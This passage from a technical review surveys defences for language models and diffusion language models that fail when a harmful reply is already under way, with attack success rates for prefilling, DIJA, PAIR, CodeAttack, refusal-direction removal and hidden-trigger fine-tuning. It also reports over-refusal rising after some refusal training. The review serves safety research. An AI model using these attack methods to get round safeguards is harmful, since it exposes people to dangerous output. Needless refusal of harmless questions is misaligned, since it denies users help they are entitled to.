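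In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) intervened in LLaDA's generation. On plainly harmful requests, fixing a compliant opening at the start raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 76.9 percentage points. On requests disguised to get past safety training, fixing "Sorry" as the first word lowered the ASR by 24.3 points. They then inserted "Sorry" in the first position at different steps out of 64. Earlier insertions helped more, and an early one lowered the ASR by about 22.6 points more than one midway through.

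They call this "denoising-path dependence". Under permanent commitment, a word fixed at step 1 influences every later prediction, whereas by step 32 the decoder has already filled much of the response. But Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, found that an affirmative token appearing at an intermediate step can still steer an aligned model towards a harmful response.

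Wang and colleagues found that when LLaDA and Dream received harmful requests, "sorry" and "can't" were most often the top prediction within the first 8% of denoising steps and the first 2–8% of positions. To find out whether time or position mattered, they used the test mentioned earlier, moving one prefilled phrase around a 128-token response. The refusal phrase was an ordinary apology, and the compliant phrase agreed to help and announced a list of steps. The table gives the ASR on StrongREJECT, in per cent.

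| Phrase and model | No phrase | Position 1 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, LLaDA base | 86.26 | 7.67 | 16.61 | 35.14 | 35.46 | 41.85 |
| Refusal, Dream base | 66.45 | 10.86 | 24.60 | 35.78 | 48.56 | 60.38 |
| Compliance, LLaDA-Instruct | 1.29 | 93.93 | 71.88 | 51.12 | 38.34 | 29.71 |
| Compliance, Dream-Instruct | 1.92 | 74.12 | 31.63 | 20.45 | 5.11 | 5.11 |

In LLaDA, committing early to a compliant phrase has a large effect even when the phrase is three quarters of the way through the text, although the effect is strongest at the start. Wang and colleagues conclude that early commitments matter regardless of position. That conclusion is too strong for Dream, where a compliant phrase in the second half raises the attack success rate by only about three points.

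They also tested how long the sensitive period lasts by committing a single refusal word at a chosen step. The benefit faded after about step 8 for the base models and steps 16–32 for the instruction-tuned ones. However, they intervened only if a refusal word was already the top prediction somewhere at that step. If such words become rarer later on, part of the fading comes from fewer interventions. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting "Sorry" whatever the model predicted, and still found that inserting it earlier worked better.

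### Refusals that the decoder never commits

Wang and colleagues found refusal words among the network's predictions even when the finished response was unsafe. They counted a refusal signal when such a word was the top prediction at any of the first 16 positions. Persistence is the longest unbroken run of steps, before commitment, in which the combined probability of the refusal words stays above a threshold.

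| Final response | Signal appears | Refusal word committed | Mean persistence, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.10% | 7.41 |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.28 |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.86 |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.77 |

In nearly every unsafe LLaDA response, a refusal word was the network's top prediction for a position at some point, but the decoder committed one in only about 1 in 24 of these responses. In the rest, another word overtook the refusal word while the position was still masked, so the decoder had no committed refusal to remove. The reverse happened in the six-position example, where "Sorry" overtook "Sure".

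The 98% figure probably overstates how close these responses came to a refusal. Wang and colleagues built their list by finding words that safety training makes more likely early in a response to a harmful request, then removing those also common in answers to programming problems. Besides "sorry" and "cannot", the LLaDA list includes "but", "information" and "provide", which could easily appear in a helpful answer to an ordinary question. The threshold for persistence is also low, at a combined probability of about 0.6%.

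The difference in commitment rates partly follows from how responses are judged, since a judge will usually call a response safe if it has "sorry" near the start. The difference in persistence is more informative. It suggests that safe and unsafe trajectories differ in how long the tendency to refuse lasts, though a model that more clearly recognises a request as harmful would also produce longer runs. Wang and colleagues then tested a decoding rule that commits persistent refusal words early.

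### Are the middle tokens more important?

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about position, arguing that the middle tokens matter more for safety. They also supplied phrases to LLaDA-Instruct before generation, using 100 harmful questions from the AdvBench benchmark, and found that the ASR rose as the phrase moved later. When the phrase was at the start, the model often began affirmatively but soon returned to a refusal. When it was in the middle, the model might open with a refusal and then abandon it to fit the phrase that followed.

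But Xie and colleagues changed the phrase along with the position. At the first token they used affirmative phrases, such as "Sure, here is", and at the 40th, 80th, 120th and 160th they used procedural ones, which introduce the next step in a set of instructions. A procedural phrase implies that the answer is already under way, so it may be more dangerous wherever it appears. Wang and colleagues kept the phrase the same and found that the effect weakened as the phrase moved further from the start.

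The studies also used different judges. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted any score above 3 as harmful, while Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard, which labels responses safe or unsafe. A response that starts by complying but then provides little information could fail one test and pass the other.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on the effect of position alone. Two other sets of results also suggest that the opening is important for LLaDA. Li and colleagues found their 76.9-point rise with a compliant opening, and Jeung and colleagues recorded an attack success rate (ASR) of 69.6% for the original LLaDA-Instruct under prefilling, against 14.6% for plain requests. However, Xie and colleagues show that a refusal at the start may not protect the rest of the response. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that a compliant phrase in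 the middle raised LLaDA-Instruct's ASR from 1.29% to 38.34%. An experiment that tested compliant phrases and refusals at every position, using a single judge, would settle most of the remaining questions.

Both studies put the phrase in place before the first step, so neither tests tokens that the model commits partway through generation. In normal use, the model usually fills in the middle of the text later. Xie and colleagues had LLaDA write 128-token responses in 32 steps and found that the average position of newly filled tokens increased almost in proportion to the step number, for harmless and harmful prompts alike. They report a similar tendency in Dream. A response with its middle already fixed and its opening still blank is therefore unusual for these models. Xie and colleagues also got better results from training refusals into the middle than into the opening, but a compliant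 phrase may not do the most damage there.

### The sampler as a separate cause

The effects described so far could all come from the network's weights, but the sampler also affects refusal. Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) compared left-to-right and diffusion sampling in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*. They conclude that the sampling strategy plays a central part in refusal, separate from what the network has learned. They also describe harmful responses with an "incomplete internal recovery", which is not visible in the text.

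Li and colleagues tested the sampler's role by varying the rule for selecting which of LLaDA's predictions to fix first, without changing the model's weights. On disguised harmful requests, the usual confidence-based rule gave an attack success rate (ASR) about 10.3 points higher than a more random one. In the early steps of these requests, one of the network's late layers gave high probability to refusal words at some positions and compliant words at others. If the compliant words end up with more confidence, the decoder fixes them first, and the remaining predictions adjust to them. Random selection makes the refusal words more likely to be fixed early, but it also makes the text less fluent.

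Results from LLaDA and Dream may therefore not apply to a model with a different sampler. DiffusionGemma, for example, uses an entropy-based rule by default, varies the temperature during generation and stops adaptively, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). Even if its weights were aligned the same way, it could commit different words in the critical early steps.

### Refusal inside a chain of thought

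A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, which gives it many more places to decide whether to refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for where four open models make this decision. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, they generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less in how far they complied than the full set of answers to that prompt. For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation among answers from the same chain averaged only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. So, at least for prompts with mixed outcomes, whether the model would refuse was not fully determined before it began to reason.

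To find where a model decides whether to comply, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the first sentence of a chain of thought, then the first two, and so on, and generated ten new continuations each time. In a version of Llama-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the outcome was often nearly certain after one sentence. For one request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 after an opening sentence that treated the question as the model's own puzzle, but 0.00 after a very similar sentence that noted that somebody was asking the question. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developers had trained it to reason about safety rules, the outcome settled more gradually. The researchers chose the 32 prompts for this comparison because the chain of thought strongly affected the outcome, so the results provide little evidence about requests that a model always refuses.

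In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to predict whether a model would refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's refusal score rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

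They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate against poorly aligned models below 10%.

The two studies seem to conflict on the same DeepSeek-trained Llama model, since one finds an early decision and the other a late reversal. The probe may detect that a request is harmful rather than that the model intends to refuse. Its refusal examples came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to tell the two kinds of request apart. The model might then represent the request as harmful throughout its reasoning, even when its first sentence has already made compliance almost certain. Running the probe on reasoning chains whose outcome is known from repeated sampling would test this. The attention-head result does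 suggest that whatever the probe detects affects the final answer.

Reasoning can also spread the effects of safety training further through a response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) applied the KL measurement to a reasoning model trained to use its reasoning for safety decisions. Divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the reasoning and final answer on safety prompts, but very low on general prompts. Writing from left to right therefore doesn't make shallow alignment inevitable, although sustained divergence doesn't guarantee that the model would recover from a contaminated state.

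## Can training teach a left-to-right model to refuse from any point?

Training can make a left-to-right model much more likely to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer, but none of the methods described here guarantees it. Ordinary refusal training rarely includes partly written harmful answers, so most of these methods add them. Developers take a harmful request, write the start of a harmful answer as if the model had written it, and train the model to refuse from there. They compute the training loss only on the refusal, so the model isn't trained to write the harmful part.

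A model that refuses after 20 harmful tokens may have learned to refuse only at the depths it saw in training. It could still fail after 500 tokens, or lose the ability when somebody fine-tunes it again for another purpose.

### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues tried the simplest version, which is to train the model on "safety recovery examples". Each example has a harmful request x, a harmful response h and a refusal r. The training text is the first k tokens of h followed directly by r, so an answer may stop in the middle of its first step and continue with "I cannot fulfill your request".

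They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with the loss

loss = α · E[ −log p(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log p(y′ | x′) ]

where E is an average over training examples, and −log p is small when the model gives the desired text a high probability. The first term trains the refusal. Half the time k is 0, which makes it ordinary refusal training, and otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests x′ with the original model's own answers y′, to stop the model's normal behaviour from changing. The weight α was 0.2, and there were only 256 harmful requests.

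With 5 harmful tokens prefilled, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. All the prefills tested were within the range of depths used in training. The method helped less against GCG, an automated search for adversarial prompts, where the ASR on the HEx-PHI requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

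### A refusal target at every position

A recovery example contains a single turn from harm to refusal. Once the model has written "Sorry", the rest of the refusal is easy to predict, so most of the training signal comes from that one turn. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) added a second loss that trains the model to turn to refusal at every position of the harmful response. They call the method decoupled refusal training because it separates refusing from the start of the response, where refusals usually occur. Of 480 refusals they collected from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only 2 had their first refusal word after the fifth token.

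For a request q, a refusal r and a harmful response h, the loss is

loss = −log p(r | q, first k tokens of h) − Σ log p("sorry" | q, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

where k is random and the sum runs over every position t of the harmful response. The first part is essentially a recovery example. The second asks for the single word "sorry" at each position, whatever harmful text has come before.

Suppose a user asks for a scam email and the harmful response begins "Sure, here is the". If k is 3, the first loss trains the model to continue "Sure, here" with a full refusal. The second loss produces the five targets below. The probabilities are invented. The last column shows the push on the logit of "sorry", which is 1 − p as before.

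| Harmful text so far | Target | Model's p("sorry") | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | sorry | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Sure | sorry | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Sure, | sorry | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Sure, here | sorry | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Sure, here is | sorry | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Standard refusal training pushes the model toward refusal strongly at the start of a response, then more weakly as the response continues. When the model is trained to refuse from any point, the push gets stronger further into the response, because the model is least likely to refuse there.

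Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary instructions, then judged the responses by hand. The average ASR over six tests fell from 70.6% to 8.8%, while the average helpfulness score barely changed (81.9 to 81.4). They also tested each loss separately. On their CompletingAttack test, where the model continues plain text outside the chat format, recovery examples alone lowered the ASR from 95.0% to 25.0%, and both losses together lowered it to 4.0%. On CodeAttack, which uses programming tasks, recovery examples alone made little difference (86.0% against 88.0%), but the second loss alone lowered the ASR to 28.0%. Preference training on the same safe and harmful responses didn't help on CodeAttack, so the gain seems to come from the target at every position and not merely from seeing harmful text.

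The trained model did refuse later in its responses. With the second loss, 22.3% of safe responses contained a refusal word after the 30th token. A late refusal might come after the model has already given harmful information, so Yuan and colleagues rescored the responses with a stricter rule that counted any harmful step as a failure. The results hardly changed, which means the model usually refused before it gave a harmful step.

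The training also caused over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. This is not very surprising, because the method trains the model to produce "sorry" as the next word at thousands of positions, with no matching examples of a suspicious opening that turns out to be fine. Adding 200 XSTest questions to the training data lowered the refusal rate to 18.0% but raised the attack success rate from 8.8% to 13.2%. The lower refusal rate was measured on the remaining XSTest questions, so the improvement may be smaller on borderline questions from other sources.

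### Training with the refusal direction removed

Harmful text in the context is one way to put a model in a bad state. Another is to interfere with its internal activations. Earlier research found that refusal in many chat models depends heavily on a single direction in activation space, which researchers can estimate by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. If r̂ is this direction, scaled to length 1, they can remove it from an activation vector v:

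v′ = v − r̂ (r̂ · v)

If r̂ = (1, 0) and v = (3, 4), removing the component of v along r̂ leaves (0, 4). A model treated this way mostly stops refusing.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained models to refuse even when the refusal direction was removed at random places. Their method, DeepRefusal, selects each layer with probability p, then each token position within the selected layers with probability p. At their preferred setting of p = 0.5, it removes the direction from about a quarter of the layer-and-position combinations on any pass. This is meant to make the model rebuild its refusal from whatever is left. They also included recovery examples with harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens.

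The table gives the ASR for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent. All the trained versions used the same data.

| Training | Prefilling | CodeAttack | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.8 | 87.1 | 92.5 |
| Refusals only | 82.7 | 58.8 | 83.5 |
| Refusals and recovery examples | 3.0 | 46.7 | 77.7 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepRefusal without recovery examples | 83.7 | 5.2 | 0.0 |

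The most informative result is in the last row, where the model trained without recovery examples completely withstood the removal of its refusal direction but failed under prefilling about as often as before. Spreading a refusal mechanism more widely through the network therefore does not necessarily make it work later in the response. The two kinds of training protect against different attacks, and on this evidence nearly all of the protection against prefilling comes from recovery examples.

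DeepRefusal was less successful on some other models. CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time against Mistral-7B. Over-refusal rose with p, from 20.0% with no ablation to 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% at p = 1. Llama 3's score on MT-bench, a test of conversational quality, fell from 6.89 to 5.94.

A wider comparison suggests such trade-offs are common. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models with supervised refusals, refusals with written reasoning, and preference data. No method spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general capability and keeping refusal easy to correct with small edits.

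### Changing the order of training

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) obtained deeper alignment without recovery examples. Their method, Staged-Competence, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour a safe response over an unsafe one by a wider margin than a fixed reference model does. Staged-Competence changes the order of the examples and updates the reference model.

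It begins by asking how hard each example is for this particular model. The untrained model answers the prompt, and an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, measures whether the answer is closer to the safe or the unsafe response:

margin = cos(answer, safe response) − cos(answer, unsafe response)

The method sorts the examples from easiest (highest margin) to hardest (lowest margin) and divides them into three equal groups, one for each stage of training. Within a stage, the number of available examples grows roughly with the square root of the time elapsed, so about half the group is available after a quarter of the stage. After each stage, the trained model becomes the reference model for the next.

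To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues took 200 unsafe responses and computed, at each position t,

suppression = log p_unaligned(yₜ) − log p_aligned(yₜ)

Averaged over three models, mean suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. These values are natural logarithms, so standard DPO cut the probability of a typical unsafe token to about 1/27 of its former value, and the staged method cut it to about 1/8,100.

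That is a very large difference, but suppressing one harmful wording doesn't necessarily produce a refusal, because the probability could go to a different harmful wording. Prefilling tests directly whether the model refuses, and the gains there were smaller. The ASR fell from 41.6% to 29.1% for Llama-3-8B, from 60.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% for Yi-1.5-9B. Updating the reference may explain part of the increase in suppression, since it lets the model move further from its starting point at each stage. It doesn't explain all of the gain under prefilling, because an earlier staged method with the same updates did worse on all three models.

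Kumar and colleagues mainly used models already stripped of their built-in safety training, to see what their own training added. Over-refusal stayed near zero. Attacks still succeeded 15–29% of the time, which is perhaps about what one should expect, since none of the training examples switches from harmful text to a refusal.

### Recovering from flawed reasoning

Reasoning models have the same weakness in their chains of thought. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning and had another model continue from them. On StrongREJECT, the DeepSeek-trained Llama-8B tended to follow the reasoning it was given, whether safe or unsafe. It gave safe answers 57.83% of the time on its own, 45.05% when continuing from a less safe model's reasoning, and 71.24% when continuing from a safer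 model's.

RECAP is a training method that uses reinforcement learning. For some prompts, the model has to continue from supplied reasoning that leads towards the wrong response, which is compliance for harmful requests and unnecessary refusal for harmless ones. The reward depends only on the final answer, and the update covers only the tokens the model wrote after the supplied reasoning.

This deals with a problem from the earlier discussion of training signals, namely that reinforcement learning gives almost no weight to states the model rarely reaches. RECAP puts the model in those states deliberately. The model writes several answers from each starting point, and the algorithm scores each one against the rest of its group:

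advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 2 of 8 answers recover and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the recoveries get an advantage of +1.73 and the failures get −0.58. If all 8 fail, their rewards are identical and the algorithm discards the prompt. So the model must recover at least occasionally before this kind of training can make recovery more common.

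Peng and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. The natural comparison is ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The table shows percentages for the Llama-8B model, and higher is better on every measure.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe answers | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 |
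| StrongREJECT with flawed reasoning, safe answers | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 |
| WildJailbreak, safe answers | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 |
| XSTest, helpful answers | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 |
| MATH-500, correct answers | 81.00 | 82.20 | 83.60 |

Ordinary training scores almost perfectly on plain requests, but it falls well behind RECAP when the reasoning starts badly. It also does worse than RECAP on WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests and supplies no reasoning. RECAP also avoided the rise in over-refusal that Yuan and colleagues saw, probably because it trains recovery in both directions, so a model can't do well by always turning towards refusal.

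The results depended on how often reasoning was supplied, how long it was, and whether it was safe. Safety rose and then fell as more of the harmful prompts came with supplied reasoning, and Peng and colleagues chose half as the best balance between safety and helpfulness. When every harmful prompt had it, the model got no practice at starting safe reasoning by itself and did worse. Passages generally helped more as they grew from 100 to 500 words, but 700 words was too long. Supplying *safe* reasoning was worse than supplying none, because the model could earn the reward just by continuing it.

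The ability also carried over to conditions outside the training set. Most of the tests used flawed reasoning from a different model than the one used in training. When Peng and colleagues replaced the whole chain of thought, leaving the model no chance to reconsider before answering, the Llama model gave safe answers 98.08% of the time, compared with 70.29% after ordinary reinforcement learning. When they overrode the reasoning repeatedly, its rate of safe answers fell from 98.72% after one round to 97.44% after three, while the rate for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning fell from 79.23% to 69.65%.

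### Beyond the trained depth

RECAP's results concern reasoning that precedes an answer. For harmful text within the answer itself, *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of whether a model can refuse at depths it wasn't trained on. The paper's own method works during generation and is covered in a later section, but one of its comparison models was Gemma-2-9B trained to refuse mid-response using Qi and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues prefilled 500 harmful tokens, well beyond the original recipe's limit of 100.

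| Requests from | Ordinary Gemma-2-9B, refusals (%) | With recovery training, refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4 | 58.1 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3 | 47.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0 | 61.3 |

Recovery training evidently taught the model something more general than "refuse within the first 100 tokens", since the ordinary model almost never refused at this depth. But the trained model still failed to refuse about half the time. Zhang and colleagues describe this as pushing the failure point deeper, so an attacker can still use a longer prefill. Their count is approximate. They searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so they would miss a later refusal and would count an apology followed by more harmful text as a refusal. Over-refusal on XSTest was no worse than before training (12.8%, compared with 14.0%).

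Another attempt to strengthen the later positions had less success. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B had an ASR of 44.5% under prefilling after training with the paper's method, compared with 69.3–73.4% for rival methods of preserving safety. But the model's ASR was 47.4% before its safety was compromised, so on this test the method did little more than restore the original level of protection.

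### After further fine-tuning

People often fine-tune a finished model for their own tasks, and this can remove its safety training even when the new data are harmless. Qi and colleagues suggest a reason. Chat models assign very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas task data usually begin directly with the answer. This mismatch causes large updates to the model's predictions for the first few tokens, which may also disturb the openings it uses to refuse. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, most of the damage came in the first 10 training steps, when the ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.1%.

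Their remedy is a fine-tuning loss that holds the first few tokens close to the original model. For the token yₜ at position t, it is

lossₜ = −(2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · log[ p_new(yₜ) / p_original(yₜ) ] )

The ratio is the token's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the original, given the same preceding text. Its logarithm is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive when fine-tuning has made the token more likely. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) flattens for large z, so raising the token's probability further barely lowers the loss. The constant βₜ sets how soon this happens at each position, and the factor 2/βₜ makes the first update the same size as in ordinary fine-tuning.

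The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2σ( βₜ · log[ p_original(yₜ) / p_new(yₜ) ] )

The weight starts at 1. If fine-tuning makes a token ten times as likely, for example by raising the probability of "Sure" from 0.001 to 0.01, the weight falls to 2/(1 + 10^β). Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest, which gives weights of 0.48, 0.02 and 0.89. So learning nearly stops at positions 2 to 5 and continues almost normally after that.

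The table shows the ASR (%) of Llama-2-7B-Chat after further fine-tuning. The fine-tuning in all four columns includes a warm-up, which keeps the first 10 updates small.

| Fine-tuning data | Original model, ordinary loss | Original model, constrained loss | Recovery-trained, ordinary loss | Recovery-trained, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 89.4 | 4.6 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
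| "Identity shifting" (obedient persona) | 44.8 | 8.1 | 37.0 | 3.0 |
| Hidden trigger, trigger present | 80.5 | 10.9 | 83.6 | 12.7 |
| Conversation summaries | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Database queries | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| School mathematics | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Recovery training makes the model more robust to harmless fine-tuning but gives little protection against someone trying to undo it. The constrained loss protects much better against fine-tuning on harmful data. But on harmless data it adds less than the headline comparison suggests, because the warm-up alone cut the ASR after ordinary fine-tuning on summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%.

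Concentrating the constraint on the opening is important. When Qi and colleagues used β = 0.1 everywhere, the ASR after fine-tuning on harmful examples was 86.2%. With β = 2 everywhere it was 0.5%, but the model could no longer learn the new task. Its accuracy after fine-tuning on school mathematics was 2.1%, compared with 37.4% under the uneven setting. The constraint also works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses it. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can do that, but someone who has downloaded the weights can choose the ordinary loss.

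### Why a better chance of recovery is not a guarantee

Suppose a model has started a harmful answer and has a 5% chance of turning back at each new token. On average, it writes 19 more harmful tokens before it refuses. After 50 tokens, it is still complying in about 8% of cases (0.95⁵⁰). If the chance stays at 5%, the model will turn back if the response is long enough.

If the chance of refusing shrinks as the harmful text grows, the model may never refuse. When the 5% per-token chance halves every 20 tokens, about 23% of responses continue to comply however long they run. The weaker results at 500 tokens suggest that recovery-trained models do become less likely to refuse as the harmful text gets longer. Even a successful recovery may come too late, because a left-to-right model can't withdraw what it has already written unless the decoder allows backtracking.

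The martingale argument still applies after training. The risk starts lower but can still rise during a response. To rule this out, the model would need to recover with certainty from every contaminated state it can reach. Training alone can't guarantee this recovery when the decoder samples from the full distribution, because a standard language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero.

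Test scores are also averages, and an attacker can look for the exceptions. RECAP's 98.70% on StrongREJECT's 313 requests still leaves about four unsafe answers. Lyu and colleagues found that a model can be diverted into a harmful answer even after a long refusal, a case that ordinary recovery examples don't cover. To train against the worst case, their method samples several contaminated states along each response, picks the one from which the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, and trains the model to return to a refusal from there. This made models more robust to the diversion they had found, while results on prefilling stayed competitive with other methods. But the method can only pick from the states it samples, and an attacker may find a worse one.

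## Can training make diffusion models refuse at any denoising step?

A diffusion model can reach far more contaminated states than a left-to-right model. For a harmful answer of 128 tokens, a left-to-right model has 128 possible partial versions, because it writes the tokens in order. A diffusion model can fill in any combination of positions, which gives 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, versions. A training set can contain only a tiny fraction of these, so training has to teach the model something that generalizes to the rest.

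Researchers have tried this in three ways. A2D trains the model to end the response when harmful text appears, Recovery Alignment trains it to return to a safe answer, and MOSA trains it to refuse in the middle of the response. On LLaDA, Recovery Alignment usually works when about an eighth of the tokens come from a harmful answer, but only about half the time when a quarter do.

### What refusal training leaves out

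Yamabe and Sakuma, in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, explain the gap by comparing two conditional probabilities. Let q be a harmful request, r a harmful response to it, s₀ the fully masked row, and sₜ the row at step t with some tokens of r already in place. Refusal training lowers p(r | q, s₀), the chance of writing r from a blank start. But in general

p(r | q, sₜ) > p(r | q, s₀)

and lowering the right-hand side doesn't necessarily lower the left.

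To see why, suppose that every route to r passes through one contaminated state. Then

p(r | q, s₀) = (chance of reaching sₜ) × p(r | q, sₜ)

With invented numbers, this might be 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018. Training can make the result ten times smaller by cutting the first factor to 0.002 and leaving the second at 0.90. Any test that starts from a blank row will then show a large improvement, but anyone who puts the model directly into sₜ will still get the harmful response nine times out of ten.

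Ordinary training uses random masking, so it covers partly filled rows as well as blank ones. But when the training response is a refusal, the visible tokens are pieces of that refusal. Training therefore omits rows that contain pieces of a harmful answer and still end safely. Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on refusals with variable masking, and its attack success rate under DIJA, the template-filling test, fell only from 82.9% to 79.6%.

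Yamabe and Sakuma measured the problem by placing tokens from a harmful answer in the row as if the decoder had committed them. With 128 positions and 128 steps, contamination at step t meant about t harmful-answer tokens at random positions. By step 4, the probability of common refusal phrases had fallen almost to zero. In a separate probe with one request, some unrelated words also made a refusal less likely, while words for weapons had no consistent effect, perhaps because refusals often mention them. LLaDA's refusals are worded so uniformly that a committed word that doesn't fit the usual phrasing probably makes a refusal less likely, even if the word is harmless.

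### A2D trains the model to stop

The name A2D stands for "Any-Order, Any-Step Defense". For each training example, the method draws a number t between 0 and 1 and sets a masking rate

λ = (1 − ε)t + ε

where the small constant ε keeps the rate above zero. It masks each token of the response with probability λ, and the network predicts what belongs in the gaps. The loss is

loss = −Σ log p(targetᵢ | request, partly masked response)

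summed over the masked positions. If the response is harmful, the target at every masked position is the end-of-sequence token, which marks where a response stops. If the response is safe, the target is the original token.

Suppose a user asks for a script to defraud bank customers, and the harmful response contains the sentence below. With λ = 0.4, the method masks about three of the seven words.

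| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response | Tell | them | their | account | has | been | frozen |
| After masking | Tell | □ | their | □ | has | been | □ |
| Ordinary target | | them | | account | | | frozen |
| A2D target | | end | | end | | | end |

If the model gives "end" a probability of 0.03 at position 4, the same 1 − p rule gives a push of 0.97 on its logit. Every gap in a harmful response has "end" as its target, even where the missing word is a harmless one like "them", so the model has to use the surrounding text to distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones. In a bank's warning about fraud, the targets for the same gaps would be the original words.

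This closely resembles decoupled refusal training, which trains a left-to-right model to say "sorry" after every harmful opening. A2D trains a diffusion model to stop instead, and because it masks positions at random, the harmful context can lie on either side of a masked position. The masking rate is also random, so training covers early and late stages of generation, and the random positions keep it from favouring any decoding order.

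Jeung and colleagues applied A2D to models that already had safety training. Their appendix lists 3,021 examples from BeaverTails, although the main text gives a total of 30,000. Of the 3,021, 1,733 are harmful requests with unsafe responses. The rest have safe responses, some of them to harmful requests, so the model also continues to train on written refusals.

The table shows LLaDA's ASR (%) on 160 HarmBench requests. PAIR uses an attacker model to revise the prompt repeatedly, and ReNeLLM disguises the request as part of another task.

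| Test | Original | Refusal training | Preference training | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroshot (fixed prompts) | 14.6 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 77.5 | 65.4 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5 | 41.7 | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| Prefilling | 69.6 | 65.8 | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| DIJA | 82.9 | 79.6 | 45.0 | 1.3 |
| Average | 60.2 | 51.5 | 21.6 | 6.8 |

Preference training comes a distant second. It compares a safe response with an unsafe one and masks both at random, so the model sees partly filled harmful answers and learns to make the remaining harmful words less likely. But the training doesn't show it what to write in their place, which may explain the weaker result.

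A2D also lowered the average ASR from 40.2% to 2.8% on Dream and from 58.4% to 9.1% on LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with further preference training. With A2D, the divergence from the base model stayed high throughout generation instead of fading quickly as before. However, Singh reports that A2D did worse than no defence when an attacker could edit the generation state.

Jeung and colleagues repeated three of the tests with five decoding orders to check whether A2D works in any order. Each cell gives LLaDA's ASR before and after A2D.

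| Decoding order | PAIR | ReNeLLM | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 71.3 → 22.5 | 51.9 → 18.8 | 81.3 → 1.3 |
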